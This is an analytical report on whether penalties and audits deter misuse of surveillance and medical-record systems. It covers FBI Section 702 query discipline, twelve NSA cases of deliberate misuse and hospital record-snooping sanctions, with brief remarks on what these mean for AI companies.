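By this stage, few errors remained for a penalty to deter. Staff ran 9,089 US-person queries in the year after RISAA, and 68 failed the standard. Of these, 37 failed only because of a typing mistake. In another 13, the user did not narrow the search properly, usually because they forgot a limit that an attorney had approved. Only 18 lacked sufficient facts. Another 49 queries met the standard but lacked the attorney's approval. Nearly half of those came in the first two months of the new rule, when staff were presumably still getting used to it.

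Comparisons between years need some caution. Before RISAA, the lawyers usually sampled 20 to 30 field offices over short periods, and the pandemic disrupted their visits. They now review every search that the FBI labels as a US-person query. Batch jobs also distort the older figures, because if two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the standard, all 50 queries count as improper.

A single employee can also change the violation rate. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI queries reviewed broke a rule, mostly because one analyst had misunderstood the procedures. Without that analyst, the rate would have been 1.61%. The penalties had been in force for about six months when this period began, but evidently they had not prompted the analyst to check the procedures.

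The error rate can also fall without anyone's judgement improving. If nervous staff give up every search they have doubts about, the remaining searches will be safer, but some useful searches will be lost along with the bad ones.

### The fall in searches

FBI staff now run far fewer searches for information about Americans than they used to. The official counts cover December to November, and recent ones include each distinct search term only once.

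| Year ending in November | US-person query terms used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The new default can explain much of the fall up to 2022 but not the fall since then. The number dropped by 90% from 2023 to 2024, which was the first full year of the penalties and also the year RISAA made an attorney's approval mandatory.

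Part of the decline in searches is surely good. The surveillance court observed in April 2024 that fewer searches meant less intrusion on Americans' privacy, and many of the searches that stopped may have been pointless. But several officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General they were highly concerned that staff were no longer running searches they should, and might miss a threat. The Inspector General gives no example of the FBI missing a threat this way.

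Witnesses offered three explanations besides the removal of unnecessary searches. The first was paperwork, since a US-person query now needs a written justification and a long approval form. The second was "audit fatigue", because two offices review every US-person query and both may come back with questions. The third was fear of discipline. In one account, employees reasoned that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Many queries return nothing, so even a little trouble or risk could deter someone from running one.

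Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically analysed why the FBI's searches fell. A general decline in the need for such searches seems unlikely. The other three agencies with access to the data, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, together used or approved 4,684 US-person terms in 2022 and 7,724 in 2025. Their counts are not strictly comparable with the FBI's, but the opposite trends suggest a cause specific to the FBI.

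The evidence for fear in particular is second-hand. Several witnesses had heard colleagues talk of "FISA jail", meaning the consequences of running an improper query. None of the employees the Inspector General interviewed admitted to being reluctant to search. Employees may not like to tell an investigator that they are avoiding part of their job, but they can also exaggerate when talking to colleagues.

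If staff were afraid, the six formal penalties are unlikely to have been the only reason. An employee was far more likely to go through an investigation that ended in no finding than to be penalized. Some waited months for a decision, and those whose access was suspended could not use the data in the meantime. For them, the process may have been worse than the first penalty step. Nagin similarly suggests that being caught can deter people more than the formal sentence does. At the FBI, though, people who had mistyped a name were also investigated.

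The FBI caused some of the delay by applying the procedures to any improper query that came to light after June 2023, even if the employee had run it earlier, which created a backlog. Some employees therefore faced penalties that had not existed when they ran the query. The FBI later added a fast track for employees with no more than three queries that were improper because of typing mistakes.

FBI attorneys have been trying to reassure staff that the procedures are not meant to be punitive unless someone is repeatedly negligent or commits misconduct. Almost every witness thought it would help to have a practice system where people could learn to write queries without risking a violation, but the FBI's main search system is too old to include one.

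Controls may also make penalties less frightening. Since the month the penalties began, at least one mid-sized field office has required a written justification and an attorney's approval for every Section 702 query, including searches for foreigners. Agents and analysts there said they appreciated the "top cover". An employee with an attorney's approval on file has less reason to worry about being punished for an honest mistake.

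The fear may be wearing off, or searching may at least have stopped declining. The number of US-person search terms rose by about a third in 2025. Searches in sensitive categories, such as politicians, journalists and religious leaders, rose from 227 to 839. The FBI attributed this to operational need and to staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but had not formally studied the reasons.

One possible side effect is that staff avoid running queries and read through the data by hand instead. The Justice Department has anecdotal evidence that some do this, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Reading by hand is slow, and it could expose more of an American's private messages than a well-designed search would. If the practice is common, the count of queries overstates how much privacy Americans have gained.

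### Can the FBI discipline itself?

Civil-liberties groups want a stronger safeguard than internal discipline. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains their argument that the FBI should need a judge's warrant before it searches the data for an American. Under the accountability procedures, an FBI official decides whether a search was negligent. The procedures also apply only to searches that break the rules, while many critics object to searches that the rules allow.

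Justice Department lawyers, not the FBI's own disciplinary system, found the mass searches of 2019 to 2021 and reported them to the court. The penalties followed only after questions from Congress. The FBI's internal audit office has never been fully staffed. In 2025 it had more than a dozen vacancies, and the FBI moved it into the Inspection Division and abolished the senior post at its head.

Internal discipline can also fail because the logs are incomplete. From 2014 the FBI's main search system had a filter that let users pick out one participant's messages from a set of results. In August 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers began to suspect that each use of the filter was a new query, and they later concluded that it was. The system had kept no record of these queries. The lawyers thought most had probably met the standard, because they only narrowed a search the user had already run,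 but they could not check, so nobody could hold users to account for any that had not. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper logging.

Defenders of the system reply that it already has outside checks. The Justice Department's lawyers don't work for the FBI, they audit every search labelled as a US-person query, and they must report violations to the court. Congress receives an annual account of the penalties. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff add that a query collects nothing new, and call the protections stronger than those of any comparable programme in American history that they know of. (The Board itself has not voted on their report.)

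This answers only part of the objection. The FBI's penalties are subject to real outside scrutiny and would probably be much weaker without it. But the auditors belong to the same department as the FBI, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on their judgements without re-examining individual queries. A low violation rate also doesn't show whether an agent who follows every rule should be able to read an American's messages without a judge's permission. A warrant requirement would address that question directly, but it wouldn't prevent typing mistakes.

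The dispute over warrants helped cause Section 702 to lapse on 12 June 2026. On 5 June, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later, a House bill that needed a two-thirds majority failed by 198 votes to 218. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Thomas Massie, one of 19 Republicans who opposed the bill, demanded a warrant requirement for US citizens in return for Republican support.

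Collection has continued all the same. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that the law allows this until the surveillance court's latest annual approval, given in March, runs out. In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were also pushing for renewal before the new Congress took office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill.

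The FBI adopted its penalties before RISAA required them, so it could keep them whatever Congress decides. The outside audits are less certain to continue, because RISAA required the Justice Department to review every US-person query only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended that the department continue the reviews after that date, partly because the FBI's own audit office lacked the staff and expertise to take over.

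## Twelve deliberate misuses of NSA surveillance systems

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, has a longer record than the FBI of staff spying for private reasons. In August 2013, after news reports of deliberate misuse, Senator Chuck Grassley asked the agency's Inspector General, George Ellard, for details. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied on 11 September that there had been 12 substantiated cases of it since the start of 2003.

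Eight of the twelve people spied on a spouse, a partner or an ex, a practice nicknamed LOVEINT after SIGINT (signals intelligence). Some ran queries, while others "tasked" a phone number, meaning they told the system to start collecting its communications, sometimes including the content of calls.

The case numbers below are Ellard's. Most of the delays are approximate, because the letter usually gives only years.

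| Case | Employee | Conduct | How it came to light | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian | Queried his girlfriend's phone number and his own, 2004 | Confessed before a polygraph (lie-detector) test | 7 years | Retired before discipline |
| 2 | Civilian | Tasked his girlfriend's phone for about a month, 2003 | Confessed during a polygraph test and interview | 2 years | Retired before the investigation ended |
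| 3 | Civilian | Tasked a number from her husband's phone and collected his calls, 2004 | Reported herself | Same year | Resigned before proposed dismissal |
| 4 | Civilian | Tasked nine women's phones and listened to calls, about 1998 to 2003 | One of his sexual partners told a government employee, who reported it | Up to 5 years | Unpaid suspension during the investigation; resigned before discipline |
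| 5 | Civilian | Targeted three foreign women, 2001 to 2003 | Employer discovered it; means not given | Unknown | Resigned before discipline |
| 6 | Civilian | Accessed the communications of two foreigners, date not given | Polygraph test | Unknown | 10-day unpaid suspension; a year without promotions, awards or routine raises; loss of a planned transfer |
| 7 | Civilian | Tasked the phones of her boyfriend and other foreigners, 2011 | Admitted it during another investigation | Same year | Resigned before discipline |
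| 8 | Military | Queried an ex-girlfriend's six email addresses, 2005 | Audit | 4 days | Demotion; half pay for two months; 45 days of restriction and extra duty |
| 9 | Civilian | Repeatedly queried his girlfriend's phone number, 2005 to 2006 | NSA compliance office; means not given | Up to a year or so | Resigned before proposed dismissal |
| 10 | Civilian | Searched for information about an intelligence target's relative in the US, 2008 | Audit | Same year | Written reprimand |
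| 11 | Military | Queried his wife's communications, 2009 | Audit logs | Same year | Demotion; half pay for two months; 45 days of extra duty; loss of access to classified information |
| 12 | Military | Queried a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language, 2009 | Audit logs | Same year | Suspension of access to the database and to classified information |

### How the misuse came to light

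Audits found four of the twelve cases (8, 10, 11 and 12). Five came out through a polygraph test or the person's own admission (1, 2, 3, 6 and 7). Case 4 came out because a victim became suspicious, and Ellard didn't explain how cases 5 and 9 were discovered. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, counted only two cases found by audits, but the letter mentions audits or audit logs in all four.

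The audits also found misuse quickly. In case 8 a reviewer found the queries four days after the service member ran them, and the other three audits caught the misuse in the calendar year it occurred. Without an audit, discovery could take far longer. The man in case 4 had listened to women's calls for about five years before one of them became suspicious.

Polygraph tests work differently from audits, because intelligence staff know they will have to take one from time to time and some confess as a result. The test doesn't have to detect lies for this to happen, since the man in case 1 confessed before he took it. But he had gone seven years without consequences, and someone who left before the next test, or who kept quiet and passed, might never have faced any.

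The four cases that audits found all involved queries. Four other employees had tasked phones, which is more intrusive, and audits found none of their cases. Perhaps reviewers checked queries more closely than tasking, although Ellard gave no explanation and the numbers are small. An AI company could make a similar mistake by reviewing what staff ask a model but paying little attention to who fine-tunes it.

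Automatic blocks stopped some misuse but didn't always expose it. In case 1, the system blocked a search on the employee's home number because it belonged to an American. He still got records of his girlfriend's calls, and the block evidently didn't lead anyone to check what else he had searched for that day.

Auditing may have improved over the decade. No audit is known to have caught misuse that took place before 2005, but audits found four of the six cases that began in 2005 or later. The comparison is biased in favor of the later years, though. If a confession can come seven years after the misuse, some people who misused the systems in 2009 might not have confessed until 2016, too late for Ellard to count them.

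### Leaving before the penalty

Seven of the nine civilians retired or resigned before anyone disciplined them. The three service members could not simply quit, and the military penalised all of them. Two faced proceedings under Article 15 of the military's legal code, which lets a commander punish someone without a court-martial.

Resignation makes a penalty less certain, because an employer can't demote, suspend or reprimand someone who has already left. The agencies caught these nine civilians, but only two received a disciplinary penalty.

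Five of the other seven resigned, and unless they were already planning to leave, they lost their jobs much as they would have through dismissal. In cases 3 and 9, dismissal was already the proposed penalty. Resigning kept a dismissal off their records, which might have mattered to their next employer. The two who retired probably lost less, and the man in case 2 was already preparing to retire when he confessed.

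The two civilians who were disciplined got fairly mild penalties. One received a reprimand, and the other a 10-day suspension and a year's freeze on promotion. Ellard recorded the proposed penalty for only two of the seven who left, and both times it was dismissal. Four cases can't prove much, but they fit the idea that people will accept a mild penalty to keep a job and will leave if they expect to lose it anyway. This is a modest argument for a graduated scale, because an employer can only escalate penalties for people who stay. The argument is weaker where staff can easily find similar work, as many AI researchers can.

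If discipline is slow, an employee may leave before receiving it. The man in case 1 confessed in 2011, and the Justice Department decided that year not to prosecute him, but he had still not been disciplined when he retired in 2012.

Some penalties can still affect employees after they leave. A person who loses a security clearance may be unable to do similar work for another agency or a contractor. Someone who resigns can also still be prosecuted, and investigators referred six of the twelve cases to the Justice Department (1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11). The NSA could not find adequate records showing whether anyone had referred cases 2 and 9.

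Ellard reported the department's decision only in case 1, where it had considered charges of theft and unlawful interception. emptywheel's *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013), a post on a national security blog, states that the department never prosecuted any of them. That may well be true, but the letter doesn't confirm it for the other five cases.

Grassley wrote to Attorney General Eric Holder in October 2013 to ask whether anyone had been prosecuted, and got no answer. He asked again at a hearing in January 2014, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Department of Justice* (2018), and Holder promised a full response soon. A year later Grassley was still waiting, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Still Won't Admit If It Took Any Action Against NSA Analysts*. When the committee printed the hearing record in 2018, it had received no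 written answers from Holder.

This silence is bad for deterrence whether or not the department prosecuted anyone. If it did, few NSA employees could have learned from the example. If it didn't, resigning was a fairly reliable way to avoid further penalty. In a statement quoted by Techdirt, the NSA assured the public that in cases of intentional misuse "appropriate disciplinary or administrative action is taken", which is hard to reconcile with seven employees leaving before they were disciplined.

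### Different penalties for similar acts

The penalties people did receive varied a good deal. The service member who looked up his wife's communications lost rank, pay and access, while the one who searched a country's phone numbers for language practice lost only access. That difference seems reasonable. It is less clear why one civilian got a suspension and a year's freeze on promotion for looking at two foreigners' communications, while another got only a written reprimand for looking into a target's relative in the United States. Ellard's summaries are short, so he may have left out good reasons for the difference.

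This may be partly because no single employer handled the cases. emptywheel points out that about half of the twelve people appear to have worked for other agencies or the armed forces. Each employer applied its own discipline, and the letter mentions no common scale of penalties.

A case outside the twelve shows how much can depend on who makes the decision. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Unauthorized SIGINT Tasking* (2014) describes a Navy sailor deployed to Iraq who searched for the phone number of her boyfriend's son on 4 June 2011, her first day with access. The system blocked the search because the number belonged to an American, and both her screens turned red. She panicked, but the soldier training her told her not to worry, and neither reported the search. A local audit found it on 9 July, and she lost her access the next day.

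The sailor said the search was a training mistake and that no other number had come to mind. The Navy accepted that her actions were not malicious or intentional. It gave her a counselling letter, which it described as non-punitive, and told her to retrain and to teach her unit the rules. In January 2014 the Inspector General's office concluded instead that she had searched for the number deliberately.

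The service member in case 8 also ran his searches on his first day of access, said he was practising, and got no information from them. He lost rank and half his pay for two months. Whether someone received those penalties or a counselling letter depended largely on whether a superior believed the excuse, although searching for six addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend does look worse than searching for one number belonging to a boyfriend's son.

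The same problem would affect any scale that treats careless and deliberate breaches differently, as the FBI's does. Investigators can use a log to prove that someone typed a number, but not why they chose it. Publishing the penalties in advance therefore won't make them consistent unless the employer also judges intent consistently.

### Misuse outside the count

Twelve cases in about ten years is a small number for an agency with such powerful systems. The Center for Public Integrity suggested that either NSA staff were extraordinarily disciplined or the agency's auditing was poor at catching misuse. The letter doesn't show which is true, because it covers only people the agencies caught. It doesn't include the number of people with access, so even the rate of detected misuse is unknown. It also can't show how many others considered looking up a partner but didn't for fear of the consequences.

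There were probably more than twelve cases. Five of the twelve were discovered through polygraphs or admissions, and it is unlikely that everyone who misused the systems eventually confessed.

Critics argue that the NSA's own compliance reports show much more deliberate rule-breaking. The agency sorted violations by cause, including "lack of due diligence", which it defined as a failure to follow standard operating procedures. emptywheel's *Lack of Due Diligence* cites a report on the first quarter of 2012, in which this cause accounted for 39 of 195 incidents involving FISA authorities, 13 of 115 incidents involving database queries, and 68 of 772 violations in one large directorate. The three groups overlap, so they can't be added together. Since honest mistakes and poor training had their own categories, the post concludes that these violations were wilful.

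A second post, emptywheel's *NSA's Inspector General Appears to Be Disappearing 299 Deliberate Violations a Year* (2013), extends this to the whole agency. That directorate accounted for 89% of the quarter's violations, so its 68 cases would correspond to about 76 across the agency, or just over 300 a year. An official had told reporters that the Inspector General found an average of one intentional violation a year.

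The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An analyst who skips a required check because they are in a hurry has failed to follow procedure, which could be negligent or reckless without being a deliberate breach. The NSA's compliance director, John DeLong, denied that any of the incidents were wilful. The Intercept (2014) reviewed redacted oversight reports that the agency released that December and also found that many of them seemed to concern human error. The figure of 300 is better evidence of a lot of carelessness at the NSA, which Ellard's letter was never meant to cover.

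A stronger objection is that the count of twelve leaves out people who break the rules to do their jobs. Insurance Journal (2022) describes an experienced NSA analyst who developed a new surveillance technique that collected Americans' communications without authorisation. Many of his superiors didn't understand it. Some officials told him the work was acceptable, and others told him to stop. A colleague spent about two months raising concerns with NSA officials, who replied that there wasn't enough hard evidence. In May 2013, that colleague and another went to the Inspector General, alleging that the collection had begun in October 2011.

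In 2016 the Inspector General found that the analyst had "acted with reckless disregard" and might have broken the law. It is not publicly known whether anyone was penalised. This case and the sailor's may well be the two investigations that Ellard's letter mentions as still open in September 2013. The analyst was apparently not spying on anyone he knew, and he thought he was improving the agency's methods. His work could have done more harm than a single search for a girlfriend's number, but a penalty would have been harder to justify because some of his superiors had approved it.

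Misuse for personal reasons has continued since the letter. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that an NSA analyst searched Section 702 data for the communications of two people the analyst had met through an online dating service. It also reports that someone searched Section 702 data for information about their own prospective tenant.

More recent figures on NSA queries mostly concern compliance in general. An Inspector General's review of queries from early 2019 described one analyst who ran daily searches for several weeks, then discovered that the general counsel had not approved them and reported the mistake. According to POGO, a group that monitors the US government, the published version of the review hides how many queries broke the rules. Improper queries rose by 7.7% in the six months to November 2022 from the previous period, but the figures are not broken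 down by intent, so the increase could consist entirely of honest mistakes.

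## Hospital staff who open patient records without a reason

A large hospital lets thousands of employees open records that most of them will never need, and checks who looked at what only afterwards, if at all. In 2018, one American medical centre tested the effect of warnings using a comparison group, which the FBI's penalties never had. It sent a warning to about half of the staff it caught snooping and nothing to the rest, then counted how many in each group did it again.

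### Why hospitals leave records open

When an unconscious patient arrives at an emergency department, staff need to know about allergies and past illnesses immediately, and nobody can predict which doctor or nurse will be on duty. The patient could die if staff had to wait for permission to open the record. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, warns that patients may be at risk if the people treating them lack accurate and current information, according to *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026). Shehmar is the medical director of Nottingham University Hospitals, a National Health Service (NHS) trust with about 19,000 staff.

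Shehmar gave the statement to a public inquiry. On 13 June 2023 a man killed three people in Nottingham and seriously injured three others, and all six victims went to the trust's emergency department. The trust put no special restrictions on their records and relied on its usual controls and a policy that allowed dismissal for a breach of confidentiality "even for a first offence".

The trust learned of possible snooping about 16 months later, in October 2024, and only because a lawyer for the bereaved families had asked another local trust to say who had opened the records. The first trust then audited its systems and found that many staff had looked at the records, some for no apparent reason.

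Some of this openness was unnecessary. Front-desk receptionists had the same access as ward receptionists until the trust restricted them to seeing a patient's location. The trust also considered making staff give a reason before opening a record, much as the FBI does for searches about Americans, but it had to weigh this against the risk of delaying treatment.

A hospital that checks its access logs can still miss misuse for years. UC Davis Health (2022), a Californian hospital system, routinely reviews access to its records, but it did not establish until August 2022 that one employee had been opening them without a work reason since November 2017.

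A Florida case shows what can happen when an employer punishes one offence without looking for others. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes an emergency-room clerk who sold the details of car-accident victims to the manager of two chiropractic clinics. In July 2011 the hospital dismissed him for opening the record of a doctor who had been shot dead in its parking garage, but it didn't check what other records he had opened. It would have found in the log that he had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients since late 2009. Colleagues in the same job normally viewed about 12,100 over that period.

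The clinic manager then recruited the clerk's wife, who also worked for the hospital, to continue the scheme. Her husband's dismissal didn't deter her, perhaps because the hospital had dismissed him over an unrelated record and so seemed not to have noticed the rest. A month later a nurse complained that a stranger had phoned to offer her injured daughter a lawyer, and the hospital finally read the logs. The clerk went to prison for a year and a day, and the manager received four years.

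### The duty to punish under American law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on medical privacy, requires American hospitals to discipline staff who misuse patient data. Its Privacy Rule obliges hospitals, clinics and insurers to "have and apply appropriate sanctions" against members of their workforce who break their privacy policies. Its Security Rule requires similar sanctions for breaches of security policies, and also applies to outside firms that handle patient data. The workforce includes trainees and volunteers. Employers must have written policies for applying sanctions. The Privacy Rule's duty does not cover staff who make protected whistleblowing disclosures.

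Neither rule sets a penalty for any particular offence. In HHS's *How Sanction Policies Can Support HIPAA Compliance* (2023), the Department of Health and Human Services suggests that sanctions range from a warning to dismissal. It wants them to depend on how serious the violation was, whether it was intentional, and whether it was part of a pattern. A hospital that followed this advice might adopt a scale like this invented one:

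| Conduct | First time | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness, such as leaving a record open on a shared screen | Retraining and a verbal warning | Written warning |
| Opening a neighbour's or celebrity's record out of curiosity | Written warning or unpaid suspension | Dismissal |
| Selling information or using it to hurt someone | Dismissal and a report to the police | (The employee has already left) |

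The penalty increases both down and across the table. The FBI's steps for negligence increase only across, and a separate process handles anything worse than negligence.

HHS also advises employers to have staff acknowledge in writing that violations may bring sanctions, to give examples of prohibited conduct, and to treat managers like everyone else. It argues that people are more likely to comply if they know that violations have consequences. That is plausible, but HHS supports it with a line from its own 2003 commentary on the Security Rule, not data from hospitals.

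The duty to sanction also makes the institution answerable for failing to sanction staff. In 2018 HHS settled a case in which an employee had allegedly given a patient's information to a reporter and the employer had allegedly failed to apply appropriate sanctions. In 2017 it settled with an organisation that had put a patient's information in press releases and had allegedly been late in documenting the sanctions it imposed. Neither case involved snooping, but both illustrate Arlen and Kraakman's argument that liability can make an employer's threats to sanction staff more believable.

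### A warning on the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes an experiment at a large academic medical centre. From 1 January to 31 July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees, all professional medical staff, for opening a patient's record without permission when they were not treating that patient. The centre required prior written authorisation even for the records of relatives, friends and co-workers. Reviewers later confirmed that all of these accesses were breaches.

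That night, 219 of the employees received an email saying that the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, when it applied its usual policy to both groups.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
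| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the warning as 95% effective, which is a relative reduction. If the warned employees had reoffended at the same 40% rate as the others, about 88 would have reoffended. Only four did, a reduction of about 95%. The exact figure is uncertain because so few warned employees reoffended, and a standard calculation from these counts gives a range of 88% to 98%. In absolute terms, the hospital prevented one repeat offender for every two or three emails it sent.

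The hospital also monitored the employees who received no warning, and its system detected every violation, but they had no sign of this. Two in five opened records without a reason again, and those who did averaged more than three further violations each. Logging evidently did little to stop employees when nobody contacted them about their violations. The trial is therefore the most direct evidence available that responding to individual employees adds something to an institutional control.

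The warning email, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, threatened no penalty, so it was hardly a punishment. It may have worked by showing staff that somebody was watching, by embarrassing them, or by correcting a misunderstanding of the rules. For example, someone who opens a sick parent's chart every evening may think that being family is permission enough. Deterrence explains the effect of being watched and perhaps that of embarrassment, but correcting a misunderstanding is closer to training.

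Nearly all of the repeat violations involved the same patient as the employee's earlier violation. This suggests that many people in the unwarned group were each following one patient, perhaps a relative or a colleague, and that the email's main effect was to stop people in the warned group from doing the same. The evidence that the email kept people from opening other patients' records is weaker. The unwarned group had 13 violations involving a new patient and the warned group had none, but one employee could have committed most of the 13.

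### How much weight the trial can bear

It is unclear exactly how the hospital chose whom to warn. The study is described as a "nonrandomized controlled trial" in the paper's full title, but according to the methods section, the hospital selected the warned employees randomly. The registration, reproduced in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also lists it as a randomised trial. The paper doesn't explain the selection procedure or compare the two groups' jobs or past conduct.

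Biased selection is less of a concern here because the effect is large. If the email had no effect, the hospital would have had to put 90 of the 94 employees who reoffended in the unwarned group through biased selection alone. That would be hard to do by accident, or even on purpose. A milder bias could have inflated the 95% figure without accounting for most of it.

The paper's description of its statistical test also contains an editing error, a reference to the Medicaid costs of non-profit and for-profit hospitals that clearly belongs to another study. Anyone can recompute the main result from the counts, so it doesn't depend on that test, but the error suggests that nobody checked the text very carefully.

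A more serious concern is that the trial's lead sponsor, Protenus, sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and one of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, was its chief executive. Protenus advertises the 95% result on a promotional page, *JAMA Open Network Article*. The other two authors are university researchers, but they analysed data from which the names of staff and patients had already been removed, according to the registration text on Veeva, a clinical-trials site. They could not have checked the data against the hospital's own records. None of this means the result is wrong, but a repeat by researchers with no financial interest in it would be valuable, particularly as the trial took place at only one hospital.

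The monitoring system could also count only the violations it could trace to the same person. A warned employee who borrowed a colleague's login, or asked the colleague to look, would appear to have stopped. Staff at the Florida hospital shared passwords, and investigators had to match the access log against payroll records to prove who had used the computer.

The trial's main limitation as evidence for graduated sanctions is that nobody in it faced an escalating penalty. It compared a prompt, mild first step with no response, but didn't compare a warning with a suspension, or a scale of penalties with a flat rule of dismissal. It also doesn't show what to do with the four people who ignored the email. Because everyone in the trial had already offended, it can't show whether a published scale would have kept them from opening the first record.

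Evidence on how the severity of penalties affects hospital staff still comes from questionnaires. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* analysed 303 responses from staff at a Taiwanese medical centre and found that they were more inclined to comply if they thought penalties were likely or severe. In the survey of nurses mentioned earlier, severity made no significant difference. Both studies measured intentions rather than behaviour.

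The trial also doesn't show what happens when a hospital warns someone by mistake, because all 444 employees turned out to have broken the rules. In Nottingham, by contrast, about half of the staff the trust identified as opening the dead victims' records had a legitimate reason. An automatic email saying that they appeared to have violated a patient's privacy might make such staff slower to open a record the next time they needed one. A message asking for their reason would carry less of that risk, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one.

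### When the hospital pays

In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state agreed to pay the federal government $240,000 because 23 security guards in its emergency department had allegedly used their logins to read the records of 419 patients. The Hospitalist, a medical news magazine, reports that the hospital also had to assess its risks, produce a plan to reduce them and accept two years of monitoring. The hospital did not admit guilt.

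The hospital made the payment, which comes to about $10,400 per guard, and the guards may never have known that such a penalty was possible. Any effect on future snooping would depend on what the hospital did next. Paul Redding, a compliance consultant, told The Hospitalist that nobody had ever been able to explain to him why security guards would have access to patient records. If the guards didn't need that access, removing it would have prevented the snooping without relying on deterrence.

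After staff at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) repeatedly looked up celebrities' patient records, both individuals and the institution faced penalties. In 2008, UCLA dismissed or suspended staff who had opened Britney Spears's records. In 2010, a judge sentenced Huping Zhou, a former UCLA researcher, to four months in prison for reading records without a valid reason. In 2011, UCLA's health system paid $865,500 to settle a federal investigation into snooping on celebrity patients.

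Zhou's case fits Polinsky and Shavell's point about the limits of an employer's penalties. He began accessing records improperly in 2003, on the night he received notice that UCLA intended to dismiss him for unrelated reasons, and he went into the records system 323 times over the next three weeks. UCLA could no longer threaten him with the loss of his job, but it could have closed his account when it gave him notice, which would have been more reliable than any threat.

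Discipline, prosecution and a federal settlement all followed at UCLA within a few years, so we can't tell from its experience which of them worked. Dismissing staff for snooping on a celebrity doesn't end the problem at other hospitals, even when the dismissals make the news. In 2019 Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago dismissed dozens of employees for opening the records of the actor Jussie Smollett.

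### Ontario's fines

Since January 2024, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario has been able to fine people for snooping in health records, without going to court. The commissioner's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) imposed the first such fines, of C$5,000 on a doctor and C$7,500 on a clinic. They were also the first administrative fines by any Canadian privacy commissioner, according to Law Times' *Doctor, clinic slapped with first monetary penalty*.

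The doctor had searched a record system shared by three hospitals for newborn boys so that he could offer circumcisions at a private clinic to their parents. In less than three weeks he ran 146 searches, which exposed the details of up to 831 patients. He had completed privacy training twice and signed a confidentiality agreement, but said he hadn't realised the searches were unauthorised until a hospital's chief of staff told him. The hospitals found out because a mother, still on the ward a day after giving birth, asked how the clinic had got her number.

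The clinic was at least partly the doctor's own business, and it received the patients' details, so the two fines are not a clear example of punishing an individual and an institution together. The commissioner made no order against the hospitals whose records the doctor had searched, and only recommended that the one where he worked improve its record-keeping and information practices.

He knew of one booking that came from the calls, worth $350. In Becker's terms, a $5,000 fine outweighs the gain from that booking if the chance of having to pay is above 7%, though he presumably hoped for more bookings. Losing his position at the hospital probably hurt him more than the fine did, and it happened within a month of the first complaint. The fine followed more than a year later.

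In April 2026 the commissioner imposed a second fine, of $2,000, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Hart and Toma (2026), in *Ontario IPC Levies Second AMP Under PHIPA for Snooping in Health Records*, write that the person fined was a clerk at a children's hospital in Ottawa. A nurse there had seemed to know too much about her stepchild's care, so the hospital checked who had opened the child's record and found that the nurse's co-worker, the clerk, had done so. Unlike the hospital in Florida, it then audited everything else the clerk had opened, and found that she had read 436 patients' records without authorisation in under seven months.

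Three fines in two cases over more than two years are too few to show whether the new power deters anyone. But hospital staff can now see from the published amounts what they might be fined for snooping, and those amounts are low compared with the loss of a job.

### Discipline in Nottingham

According to the *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026), the Nottingham trust found that 98 staff had opened the records of the three victims who died. It accepted that 50 staff had a legitimate reason, and an outside barrister who reviewed those 50 cases agreed with every decision. The trust investigated the other 48 staff further.

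In spring 2026 Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust announced the first outcomes of its investigations in *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*. It had dismissed 11 people, given 12 a final written warning and given two a first written warning. They included doctors, nurses and clerical staff. By October the number of dismissals had reached 15, according to One News Page's *More NHS staff sacked over attacks victims' records* (2026). The trust was also investigating access to the survivors' records, and had placed 60 more people under formal investigation by February.

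The trust used a graduated scale, but it set each sanction by the seriousness of the misconduct and could go straight to the most severe. It published only totals, partly to avoid identifying people, so a nurse in Nottingham knows that snooping can end in dismissal but not what separated the 11 from the 12.

Neither the published threat of dismissal nor the trust's 2022 campaign against unauthorised access stopped these employees. That seems to support the view that severe penalties achieve little without detection. But most of the trust's roughly 19,000 employees never opened the victims' files, and nobody knows how many of them were tempted to but decided against it.

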